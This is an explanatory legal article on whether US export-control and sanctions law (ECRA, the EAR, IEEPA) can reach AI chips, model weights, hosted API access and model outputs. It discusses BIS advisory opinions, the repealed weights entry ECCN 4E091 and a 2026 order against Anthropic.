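# Can governments legally control foreign access to AI models, and not only their weights?

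## What is being controlled: chips, weights, access or answers?

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country or reach foreigners, mostly for national security. Sanctions, a related tool, restrict dealings with particular countries, companies or people. Export law developed to control things that are transferred, such as machine tools and missile parts, and later blueprints and source code. Artificial intelligence fits this law awkwardly because most customers of a leading commercial model never receive a copy. The model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, and customers use it over the internet.

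When a programmer in Nairobi types a question to a model running in a Virginia data centre, all of the computing happens in Virginia, and a few paragraphs of text travel back to Kenya. Whether this counts as an export became a practical question in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals two of its newest models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay from the same month, treats the question as unsettled. Part of the trouble is that the thing exported could be the chips that do the computing, the weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), remote use of the model, or the text that comes back.

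### Following one prompt

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that studied the subject in 2024, describes the weights as the numbers that determine which output a model gives for an input. Developers set the weights by training, which means running the model over enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the model predicts the text well. The program follows the model's architecture, which specifies how many layers the model has and in what order it multiplies and adds. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and enough computing power can run the model. The weights are easy to copy, since a trillion of them stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

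Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on servers they control and offer a hosted model, which customers reach through a website or, like the programmer in Nairobi, through an application programming interface (API). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an API in its glossary as a set of rules that lets software applications communicate.

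Her software puts the question, or prompt, into a message with a key that identifies her account, and sends it to the provider. The first border crossing is therefore into the United States, from Kenya. The provider's servers in Virginia check the key, and many providers also screen the text for forbidden requests. The servers then split the text into tokens, fragments about the size of a short word, and turn each token into numbers.

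The chips hold the weights in memory and use them to perform calculations on the numbers that represent the text, in an order set by the model's architecture. The result is a probability for every token the model could produce next. The server picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to get the next one. A 500-word answer takes several hundred rounds. Engineers call this whole process inference, and nothing crosses a border while it happens.

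The answer, or output, then goes back to Kenya as an ordinary web response. It may be prose, code or an image, and it is the only part of the exchange that leaves the United States. The programmer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The provider usually keeps a record. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company required 30 days' retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model so that it could study attempts to bypass the safeguards.

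Small changes to this example alter what crosses the border. Suppose the provider serves its African customers from a data centre in Europe to reduce delay. A copy of the weights has then left the United States before anyone in Nairobi sends a prompt. Or suppose the model works as an agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps. Its outputs include commands, which the user's software runs on her own machine in Kenya before sending the results to Virginia for the next step. Hundreds of messages cross the border, but they are still only prompts and answers.

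She might also rent chips from a cloud company and load her own model onto them. She would then be using American hardware remotely, but not an American model. People often call both arrangements "remote access", but they raise different legal questions.

### The four objects

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written three days after the June order, University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein separated three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any use of the running model. Chips, the subject of nearly all earlier export controls on AI, are a fourth.

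| Object | Example | Kind of law that might reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A distributor ships Nvidia processors to a buyer in Shanghai | Export control on goods |
| Weights | A developer sends its weight file to a data centre abroad | Export control on software or technology |
| Access | A programmer in Nairobi uses a model hosted in Virginia | Export control, if use from abroad counts as an export; sanctions, which can cover services |
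| Answers | A model replies with instructions for making a controlled machine | Export control on technology, if the reply contains controlled information; sanctions, subject to an exemption for information |

Chips, weights, access and answers are partial substitutes for one another, so a government that controls only one of them may achieve less than it hoped. A laboratory with chips but no weights can train its own model or download a published one. Weights are less useful without chips, especially for the largest models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that serving and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the danger among well-resourced actors. A customer who pays for access to a hosted model needs neither chips nor weights, but can use the model only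 while the account stays open.

The controls also affect different people. For a hosted model, a rule about weights alone would affect the developer's foreign employees, as Rozenshtein points out, but not ordinary customers, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. A rule about access affects every foreign customer, and Anthropic said its recalled model had hundreds of millions of users. Controlling answers is harder still, because a provider that wants to block only the dangerous ones has to judge each reply as it goes out.

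### Export control starts from an item

The main American statute on exports of civilian technology is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, carries it out through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Both start from the "item", which the U.S. Code (2020) defines as "a commodity, software, or technology". Technology includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. An export includes sending an item out of the country in any manner, and also releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, so a conversation in a Virginia office can count. The definition of an item does not mention services, but Congress declared in the same statute that national security also requires control of some activities of American persons, wherever they are.

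An exporter first has to determine whether the item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS claims jurisdiction over it. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this covers nearly everything located in the United States and nearly every item of American origin elsewhere. It also covers some foreign products, such as those in which controlled American parts exceed a set share of the value, generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed destinations. It does not cover published information.

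Whether an item that is subject to the EAR needs a licence depends mainly on what it is and where it is going. An office chair made in Ohio is subject to the EAR, for example, but its maker can sell it to most of the world without a licence. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, which covers advanced computing chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment; a D would mean software and an E technology. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99 and usually needs no licence.

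Whether an export needs a licence usually depends on whether the item is on the control list, but BIS can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of who will receive it or what they will do with it. Lawyers call this an end-use or end-user control. BIS can impose one by a general rule or by a private letter to a single company, known as an is-informed letter. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 was an is-informed letter.

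A licence permits a specific transaction, and BIS has a policy on how readily to grant one in each type of case. That policy can matter as much as whether a licence is required. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips still need a licence, but applications are now more likely to be approved.

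Hosted use may not fit this scheme, because BIS does not consider the supply of cloud computing to be an export, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a trade-law note. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items directly. BIS has since used its existing powers to act on remote access to chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for some data centres that sell computing to Chinese-owned companies, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

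Congress also listed its goals for export controls, and they suit AI better than the definitions do. They include preserving American military superiority and preventing activities meant to disrupt critical infrastructure, which is what people fear from models that can break into computer networks. Congress warned that controls imposed by one country alone work less well when foreigners can get the same item elsewhere. That makes controls on weaker models harder to justify, since many laboratories now publish weights.

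Weapons and other military items fall under a separate body of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers.

### Sanctions start from a foreign party

The second body of law restricts deals based on who the other party is. Its main statute is U.S. Congress' *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977), or IEEPA. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source is wholly or substantially abroad. The president may then regulate or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest". A new kind of threat requires a new declaration. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) writes and enforces most of the resulting rules, and a person who wilfully breaks them can face up to 20 years in prison.

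Sanctions can apply even when no item moves. An American bank can break the law by handling a payment for a sanctioned company, and so can an accountant who does the company's books. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that OFAC's sanctions on Russia already extend to certain cloud-based services. Lawyers who doubt that a prompt and its answer amount to an export therefore look to sanctions next. But OFAC has no rule that stops the programmer in Nairobi from using the model, however powerful it is, unless she, her employer or her country comes under a sanctions programme.

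IEEPA gives the president no authority over personal communications that transfer nothing of value, most humanitarian donations, or trade in "information or informational materials", a category that includes publications, films, artworks and news feeds. The last exclusion is called the informational-materials exemption, or Berman Amendment. Export control under ECRA has no identical clause, though the EAR's exclusion for published information has some of the same effect.

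### Why access matters to governments

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back. Tse and colleagues, writing for the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. NTIA explains that a hosting site can delete the file, but people who have already downloaded it can still share it elsewhere. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that has no central point at which to stop a copy. After release, the developer can neither see what users do with the model nor cut them off, and users can remove its safeguards with further training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as spreading "internationally and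 irreversibly".

The provider of a hosted model can refuse a customer, monitor for abuse, change the safeguards overnight or withdraw the model, and a government with power over the provider can order it to do so. Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 and took both models offline within hours. A government could not recall an open-weight model by sending a similar letter.

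Withdrawing access is a crude control. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users apart by nationality, so an order about foreigners shut out Americans too. It also stops only future prompts, and users keep the answers they have already received. A customer with enough saved answers can use them to train its own model, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities in this way.

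## Does export law cover model weights?

Weights are the easiest of the four objects for export law to cover. The EAR treat sending a file over the internet the same way as shipping a parcel, so a developer that copies an unencrypted weight file from Virginia to a server in Frankfurt has exported it, even if the server belongs to the developer's own German subsidiary.

Most model weights can still leave the United States without a licence. In January 2025 BIS added the weights of the most powerful models to the control list, but it never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026. The remaining restrictions depend on who receives the weights and how they plan to use them.

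### Software or technology?

ECRA covers commodities, software and technology, so BIS can control weights only if they are one of the three. The EAR define software as one or more programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions for a computer. A weight file contains no instructions, only the numbers on which the model's program operates. The usual example of technology is a blueprint, which an engineer can read to learn how to build something. Nobody can use a model without its weights, but an engineer cannot learn how to build something by reading them.

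*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the BIS regulation usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, describes AI models as "software programs" but lists their weights under a technology code. The choice of label hardly matters for a file sent abroad, because software and technology are both items under export law. It matters more inside the United States, where revealing technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export but giving her compiled software does not. The rule exempted foreign staff of companies based in the United States or in 18 partner countries, an exemption BIS would hardly have needed if it had considered weights to be compiled software.

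Weights seem to fit better as technology than as software, since they are information a person needs to use the model. A developer could argue that they are neither and so fall outside ECRA, but that argument looks weak because the statute's definition of technology uses the word "includes" and is not a closed list.

### The rise and fall of ECCN 4E091

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Much of the rule dealt with chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, an entry for the weights of advanced closed models, whose developers had not published the weights.

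BIS singled out the weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Model architectures and supporting code are often public, or a competitor can work them out. Producing new weights for an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Someone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily than someone who uses it through an API. A single theft could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model can do.

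The entry covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. A leading chip of the time sustained very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so 25,000 such chips would have needed about four months to reach the threshold. BIS used training computation as a stand-in for ability because, for a given architecture, models trained with more computation generally perform better. BIS thought controlling weights below the threshold would achieve little, because they were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models. It expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

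A count of operations is a rough measure of danger, and BIS said it would consider better measures. The count included fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, but not collecting and curating the training data. Under that wording, a developer might have kept a small model below the threshold by training it on the answers of a much larger one.

Exporting controlled weights to any country required a licence. BIS would presume that an application should be denied if the recipient was based outside the United States and the 18 partner countries, which included Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in the partner countries could receive weights under a licence exception, a standing permission that replaces individual applications. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), a law firm's summary,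 explains that the recipient had to store the weights in a facility that met standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting.

The exception also covered American and partner-country companies operating elsewhere, except in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. An American developer could therefore have stored its weights in its own secure data centre in Brazil, but would have needed a licence to give them to a Brazilian company. BIS wanted American developers to be able to serve foreign customers from nearby data centres. The rule controlled where weights were stored, but BIS stated that it placed "no new restrictions" on use through applications and APIs.

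### Weights made in other countries

The most ambitious part of the rule applied to weights that had never been in the United States. The EAR contain several foreign direct product rules, which extend American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with certain American technology or equipment. BIS added one for weights. The new rule treated a foreign data centre as a plant, the controlled chips and servers inside it as "major components" of that plant, and the weights as the plant's product.

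Suppose French engineers, working in France, had trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips that were subject to the EAR. The weights would also have been subject to the EAR. Sending them from Paris to a Brazilian company would have required a US licence, even though no American had worked on the model and the weights had never been in the United States. Sending them to a German company could have qualified for the licence exception.

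An American cloud provider might train a model for the American subsidiary of, say, an Indian company and hand over the weights without sending anything abroad. BIS warned that if the subsidiary then passed the weights to its parent, the provider could be liable for aiding an illegal export. It told providers to ask such customers whether they intended to export the model.

### Eighteen months of non-enforcement and a repeal

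Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. According to Kharon, a company that sells sanctions and trade data, BIS objected that the rule would hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". That objection concerns how the rule sorted countries, not whether the government should control weights.

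ECCN 4E091 stayed in the EAR after the announcement because a press release does not repeal a regulation. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. The entry was still formally in force in June 2026, when BIS used an is-informed letter against Anthropic.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS says "has never been enforced". Some of the Diffusion Rule's chip provisions survive, but Morrison Foerster lists ECCN 4E091 among the parts that BIS removed. The special rule for foreign-made weights applied only to weights in that entry, so it no longer covers any weights. Because BIS never enforced the entry, no enforcement case tested whether a data centre can count as a plant that manufactures weights.

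### What still applies to unlisted weights

The control list no longer has an entry written for model weights, but a specialised model could still fall under an entry written for another purpose. ECCN 4D004, for example, covers software specially designed to generate or deliver "intrusion software", a type of hacking tool. That entry could cover a model trained solely to produce such tools. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model that can also write them, because coverage depends on what the software was designed to do.

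Other weights are probably EAR99, the label for unlisted items. An American developer can send them to a customer in India or Brazil without a licence, unless the customer or its plans trigger a separate restriction. The main restrictions, in part 744 of the EAR, require a licence if, for example, the exporter knows that the recipient will use the item to develop biological weapons. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. For most of them, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including unlisted items. Embargoes on a few countries also apply to unlisted items.

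These restrictions still apply to American weights after they leave the country. If a German company lawfully received an American developer's weights and forwarded them to a Chinese company on the Entity List, it would break American law even though it sent them from Germany. Weights trained in France on American chips are not American in origin, and now that the special rule is gone, no EAR provision written for weights covers them.

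End-use controls work better for machine tools than for model weights. A machine tool is hard to move, and the seller can visit the buyer's factory. But someone who receives a weight file can forward it in an afternoon, and the exporter may have no reason to suspect it. A control-list entry avoids this problem by requiring permission before the developer exports the first copy. Today BIS can impose the same requirement on a particular developer by sending it an is-informed letter, but other developers remain free to export until they receive their own letters.

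### Why publishing weights takes them out of reach

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, technology or software is "published" once the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website is enough. Published material is generally not subject to the EAR. BIS's guidance on encryption products gives free apps and free downloads of mass-market software as common examples. Open-weight models also fit this description when anyone can download and share them.

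The exclusion takes published weights outside the EAR entirely, so the Entity List and is-informed letters don't cover them either. Both work by requiring a licence for items subject to the EAR. Once a developer has posted its weights, a Chinese company on the Entity List can download them without the developer needing a licence. BIS keeps a narrower power over Americans who personally support certain foreign weapons and military-intelligence programmes, whether or not the weights are subject to the EAR.

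Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a developer would have needed a licence to send closed weights to one company in India, and BIS would have presumed against granting it. But the developer could have published the same weights for the whole world without a licence. BIS accepted this because it knew of no open-weight model trained above the threshold and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, since small companies and independent safety researchers could work with them.

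BIS applied the same reasoning to closed models. It exempted any closed model no more capable than the best open one, whatever its training had cost, because nobody would bother to steal it when they could download one at least as good for free. Each time a developer released a stronger open model, the entry would have covered fewer closed ones.

The exclusion covers only the published file. If a company downloads an open model and trains it further in private, the new weights are unpublished. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted such weights when the additional training was modest, generally up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer that approves each download individually, or forbids recipients to share the file, may not have published it. A developer that sends weights to a foreign partner the week before release is exporting an unpublished file.

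BIS could narrow the exclusion by regulation, as it has done before. Section 734.7 keeps certain computer files for making firearms under the EAR even after someone posts them online, if the files are ready to load into a 3D printer or similar machine. A similar exception for powerful weights would require developers to seek permission before publishing, and would raise a free-speech question that Vagle regards as unsettled (*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, 2026).

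### Encrypted weights in a foreign data centre

Companies routinely store data on servers abroad, and cloud storage would be difficult to use if every backup counted as an export. Section 734.18 of the EAR therefore lists some transfers that do not count as exports. According to BIS, these include sending or storing unclassified technology or software under end-to-end encryption that meets a federal standard or is at least as strong. The sender must not deliberately store the file in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo. Data that only passes through one of these countries over the internet does not count as stored there.

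An American lab might keep a backup of its weights in a rented data centre in Ireland. The lab encrypts the file on its own systems in Virginia and keeps the key, so the Irish company cannot read the file. If the lab meets the other conditions, it has not exported the weights, and it would not need a licence even if BIS put them back on the control list. It would lose this protection if it gave the Irish company the key. The EAR treat knowingly handing over a key that would reveal controlled technology much like handing over the technology itself.

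To serve European customers from Ireland, the lab has to decrypt the weights so that the chips there can run the model. Section 734.18 protects the encrypted file but does not mention a decrypted copy in use, so the cautious reading is that the lab has exported its weights to Ireland, even if it alone controls the servers. BIS seems to have assumed this in 2025, when it wrote a licence exception to let developers keep models in secure data centres near their customers. Now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, the lab can ordinarily export the weights to Ireland without a licence.

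## Is it an export when someone abroad uses a hosted model?

Using a hosted model from abroad is probably not an export under BIS's regulations as written. A model running in Virginia is an item that BIS can control, but it stays there when someone in Nairobi uses it. Its answers cross the border, but few contain anything that needs a licence. BIS reasoned similarly about online software in three letters to companies between 2009 and 2014, but the June 2026 order to Anthropic departed from that position.

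### Two definitions of "export"

In ECRA, as codified in the U.S. Code, export "includes" shipping or transmitting an item out of the country "in any manner". In the EAR, BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) uses "means" rather than "includes" and covers an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", also in any manner. Both definitions also cover releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, but that part does not apply to a user abroad.

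The statute's definition of "export" uses "includes," which usually introduces examples, so it may cover other kinds of export. The EAR definition uses "means," which introduces a complete list. BIS has to follow its own regulation until it amends it, so an argument that works under the statute could still fail under the EAR.

BIS counts it as an export when someone in the United States transfers the registration, control or ownership of certain spacecraft to a foreigner, even if the spacecraft is already in orbit. BIS evidently thinks it can treat a change of control as an export. But it wrote that rule only for spacecraft and has no such rule for software or technology. A subscriber to a hosted model doesn't gain control of it anyway, since the provider decides what the model will do and for how long.

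An ordinary export involves an item, someone who sends or transmits it, and a destination abroad. A foreign user's prompt travels into the United States, so it is not a US export. The model is probably an item, because its weights fit the definition of technology, but nobody sends it abroad. The words "in any manner" in the definition of export cover a courier, an email or a memory stick, and in each case the item leaves the country.

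The model's answer leaves the country, so the only doubt is whether its content is software or technology. A summary of a novel is neither. Computer code is software, and instructions for machining a valve are technology, but most code and instructions are not on the control list and can go almost anywhere without a licence.

### Three letters to cloud companies

BIS answers companies' questions about how the EAR apply to their business and publishes some of its replies, with names removed, as advisory opinions. In October 2008 a company asked about renting out computing capacity over the internet, which customers would use to store data or run programs. BIS (2009) replied that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider was not sending the customer any commodity, software or technology. For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask customers their nationality.

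The company also asked whether it was exporting the results that customers took away. Under the EAR, an exporter is a person in the United States who controls the sending of an item and belongs to, or acts for, a party that mainly benefits from the transaction. BIS reasoned that the customer, not the provider, benefits from exporting the results, so the provider is not the exporter. A customer abroad cannot be the exporter either, because it is outside the United States, so in that case there is no exporter.

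Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) applies this reasoning to a case in which an American company uploads technical data that needs an export licence to an American cloud, and someone in India downloads it. The law firm expected the government to pursue the company that uploaded the data. When a programmer in Nairobi uses a hosted model, there is no American customer to pursue, so if the provider is not the exporter, it is unclear who would have to apply for a licence.

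The next letter, dated 11 January 2011 in BIS's list of *Advisory Opinions*, concerned foreign IT administrators who worked for a cloud provider and could see customers' controlled data. BIS decided that the provider did not need licences for them, because a provider that is not an exporter cannot make a deemed export. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that the word "deemed" is there to cover people who are not exporters in the ordinary sense. Braverman and Wong (2013), in *Cloud Computing*, noticed that if neither the provider nor the administrator is responsible, that leaves only the customer, who rarely knows who the administrators are. BIS did not say how it would treat other foreign employees, and the letter did not concern technology that belongs to the provider itself, as a developer's weights do.

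*Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014) is the BIS letter that comes closest to the case of a hosted model. A company had asked about online stores where customers use a program, with all its features, without downloading it, and whether foreign government customers would need a licence to use certain encryption software this way. An exporter would normally need a licence to send that software to governments outside a list of favoured countries. BIS answered that there was "no export of software". The user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so even restricted software needed no licence if it stayed on an American server.

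BIS also said the seller could export the same software to a private company abroad, under a standing permission, to run a store from a server there. If government customers then used the software on that server, BIS wrote, nobody would have reexported it, meaning sent it from one foreign country to another.

### What the letters leave open

Some cloud services also send software to the user. The National Law Review warns that a platform may load code into the memory of the user's computer, perhaps without her knowledge, to run faster. That transmits software, even if the rest of the service does not. Many AI products work partly in this way. A coding assistant, for example, may have a program on the laptop of a customer abroad that reads files and sends them to a model in Virginia. Only the laptop program has crossed the border, and if anyone can download it freely, it counts as published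 and falls outside the EAR.

Helping a foreign customer use the service can also be an export. In 2009 BIS wrote that manuals, instructions and consulting are technology subject to the EAR if they are not public and teach the customer how to use the computing capacity. Published documentation is therefore not covered, but a developer may be exporting technology if it sends engineers with private notes to a foreign customer's office.

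In 2014 BIS also wrote, without explaining, that "there may be export of technology in this context." With ordinary software, the most likely example is a customer retrieving a controlled engineering drawing. The remark matters more for a model that writes technical text, because the technology might come from the model itself and not from anything a customer stored.

AI also differs from the service BIS considered in 2009, where customers supplied the data and the provider could not see what they were running. An AI developer supplies the model, receives every prompt and often keeps a record, so it would have a harder time arguing that it has nothing to do with the results. The 2014 letter is a better match because the seller's own software did the processing. Still, BIS limited its 2009 reply to the facts it was given, and Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for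 Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) cautions that BIS never meant the letters to be a complete set of rules for cloud computing.

A service that is not subject to the EAR can still be illegal to provide, because section 744.6 lets BIS restrict Americans' support for foreign weapons programmes even when nothing is exported. BIS told the 2008 applicant that it would need a licence for any service that it knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge includes awareness that such assistance is highly probable. An AI developer whose abuse team reads a flagged conversation about producing a nerve agent could easily meet that test, but a company that rents out machines without monitoring what customers do on them probably would not.

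### Does remote use give a foreigner the same thing as a copy?

The best argument for treating access as an export is that the user may not notice the difference between using hosted software and having a copy. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, a post about the 2014 letter, observes that a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it exactly as he would a copy on his own hard drive. The argument is stronger for large AI models, which few customers could run themselves. A foreign intelligence service could use a model through an API to look for flaws in a power company's software, and a control on weights alone would not stop it.

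ECRA's stated purposes, such as preserving American military superiority, also support the government's case. Congress asked for a system flexible enough to meet new threats and wanted the government to regulate the release of critical technologies to foreigners "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction". BIS could reasonably argue that the server's location should not decide whether foreign use of a hosted model is an export.

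BIS can also adopt a new interpretation, under ordinary administrative law, if it admits the change and gives good reasons for it. Advisory opinions are letters to particular companies about particular facts, and the 2009 letter predates ChatGPT by almost 14 years.

But a subscriber does not get everything that the owner of a copy gets, because the provider keeps control of the safeguards and can close the account. The argument would also cover many things that nobody calls exports. For example, a foreign aircraft maker might pay an American laboratory to test a wing in its wind tunnel. The test report may be an export of technology, but the customer's use of the tunnel does not make the tunnel an export.

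The purposes of ECRA also do not settle what an export is. Congress's policy of restricting "the export of items" explains why BIS should control exports, but it does not make everything dangerous an export. The same list of policies calls for a "transparent, predictable, and timely" system, and suddenly changing the meaning of "export" is hard to reconcile with that.

### Seventeen years of practice

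Cloud companies have based their compliance programmes on BIS's position for nearly twenty years, according to Wise (2026), a trade lawyer. Latham & Watkins says the 2014 letter let the online software industry grow without having to treat each customer's visit as a possible export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the new position novel and notes that all three letters were still on BIS's website when Commerce wrote to Anthropic.

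An agency's past interpretations matter in court. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may give weight to an agency's reading if it has been consistent over the years. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Court said judges should not defer to an agency's new reading of its own regulations if that reading unfairly surprises companies. Wilful violations of export law can lead to prison, which gives judges another reason to want clear notice.

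Congress passed ECRA in 2018, after BIS had issued all three letters. The act defines export in almost the same words as BIS's regulation and does not mention remote use. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that Congress seems to have accepted BIS's practice on deemed exports by leaving it alone. The same inference is weaker for remote use, because it depends on letters that few members of Congress are likely to have read.

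BIS has acted inconsistently since June. When it acted on remote use of chips in November 2026, it required a licence for sending chips to certain overseas data centres that rent them out, rather than declaring that renting a chip over the internet was an export. That may only have been the more practical way to control hardware that was going abroad anyway, but it also avoided the legal problem of treating remote use as an export.

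### What an unpassed bill proves

Rozenshtein writes that the House felt it had to pass the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. Mayer Brown also concludes that BIS would need more power from Congress before it could act. Dave McCormick, one of the bill's Senate sponsors, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors use American-controlled chips remotely to train models.

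A bill that has not become law is weak evidence of what an older law means. This one shows what many House members thought in 2026, but Congress passed ECRA in 2018. Legislators also propose bills to remove doubt about existing law. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, may have been describing such a clarification when he said the bill "makes it clear" that export law covers cloud computing. The Supreme Court observed in a 1990 pensions case that Congress may decline to pass a proposal because it believes existing law already has the same effect.

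Still, judges sometimes consider failed bills. In its 2022 decision on power-plant emissions, the Supreme Court treated Congress's repeated refusal to pass similar measures as evidence against an agency's claim to a large new power. The remote access bill is a less clear case because the House has passed versions of it twice and the Senate has not voted it down. But the bill does show that BIS's narrow reading was the common understanding in Washington only five months before the Anthropic letter.

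Under the current § 734.13, the stronger argument is that access is not an export. A government lawyer would have to explain how a model that never left its server was part of an "actual" transmission out of the country. BIS could try to amend the regulation to add remote use to its list, as it did with spacecraft. The argument would then depend on the statute. Its use of the word "includes" would help BIS, but the examples that follow would not, since in each one the item itself, or technology behind it, reaches someone new.

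### Three cases

When a translator in Jakarta subscribes to a chatbot that runs in Virginia, the model is not exported. The phone app is software that left the United States when she installed it, but the EAR does not cover free public downloads. The chatbot's answers are exports only when they contain software or technology. A translated washing machine manual might technically qualify, but it needs no licence. Under the 2009 letter, the developer does not have to ask her nationality, but it would have to act if it learned that the account belonged to a team building a biological weapon.

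A Brazilian bank uploads several thousand customer letters to fine-tune a hosted model to answer complaints in the bank's style. Sending the letters into the United States is not an export. The developer trains the model on them and stores the new weights on its own servers, and the bank uses the tuned model through the API, so no weights cross the border. Even if the contract says the bank owns the tuned weights, that is not an export, because a change of ownership counts as one only for spacecraft.

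If the developer sends the bank a file of tuned weights, it has exported that file, even if the file holds only a small set of adjustments that do nothing without the original model. The file is probably unlisted and can go to Brazil without a licence. Private advice from the developer's engineers on how to prepare the training data may also be an export of technology, for the reasons BIS gave in 2009. The developer also learns more about a fine-tuning customer than about an ordinary subscriber. If it can read training data about missile guidance, it will struggle to claim it did not know what the customer was doing.

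A developer that installs its model in a Singapore data centre to serve customers in Asia has exported its weights, along with any unpublished software that runs them. The law firm Hogan Lovells compares saving a controlled file to a foreign server with sending it abroad by email. Like the American lab that served Europe from Ireland, the developer ordinarily needs no licence for this export.

The law is less certain when customers use the Singapore copy. Under the 2014 letter, a user in Vietnam does not cause a reexport, because the software stays where it is. But American law also covers in-country transfers, which ECRA defines as a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country. The item does not have to move. If a company in Singapore subscribes, BIS could argue that the weights have a new end user. The developer would reply that it is still the only user of the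 weights and that the subscriber is buying a service. BIS did not discuss in-country transfers in 2014. Its November 2026 rule on chips covers them, as Morrison Foerster explains, including when a data centre abroad starts selling large amounts of computing to Chinese-owned companies.

BIS can also attach conditions about later users to the original export. In 2009, one of its standing permissions for exporting computers already barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines, even remotely. BIS dropped that condition for clouds where nobody could tell which machine a user had reached. An AI developer, however, knows where it has installed its weights and which accounts it serves from there. If it installs a copy abroad to be closer to its customers, BIS has an export to regulate, which it would not have if the developer served the same customers from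 Virginia.

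## What if the foreign user or employee is inside the country?

American export law can apply even when nothing leaves the United States. Suppose the programmer from Nairobi moves to Ohio on a student visa and keeps using the same hosted model. Her prompts and the model's answers no longer cross a border, but the EAR treat revealing technology to her in Ohio as exporting it to Kenya. The rule fits laboratory employees who handle a model's weights or code, but it is a poor fit for people who only type questions into the model.

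### The deemed-export rule

Section 734.13 of the EAR counts releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, because an engineer who studies a blueprint in California can redraw it in her own country. Such a release, called a deemed export, needs a licence only if the EAR would require one for sending the same information to the person's country, so most deemed exports need none. BIS (2014) lists universities, high-technology research institutions and biochemical firms among the organisations that most often obtain these licences.

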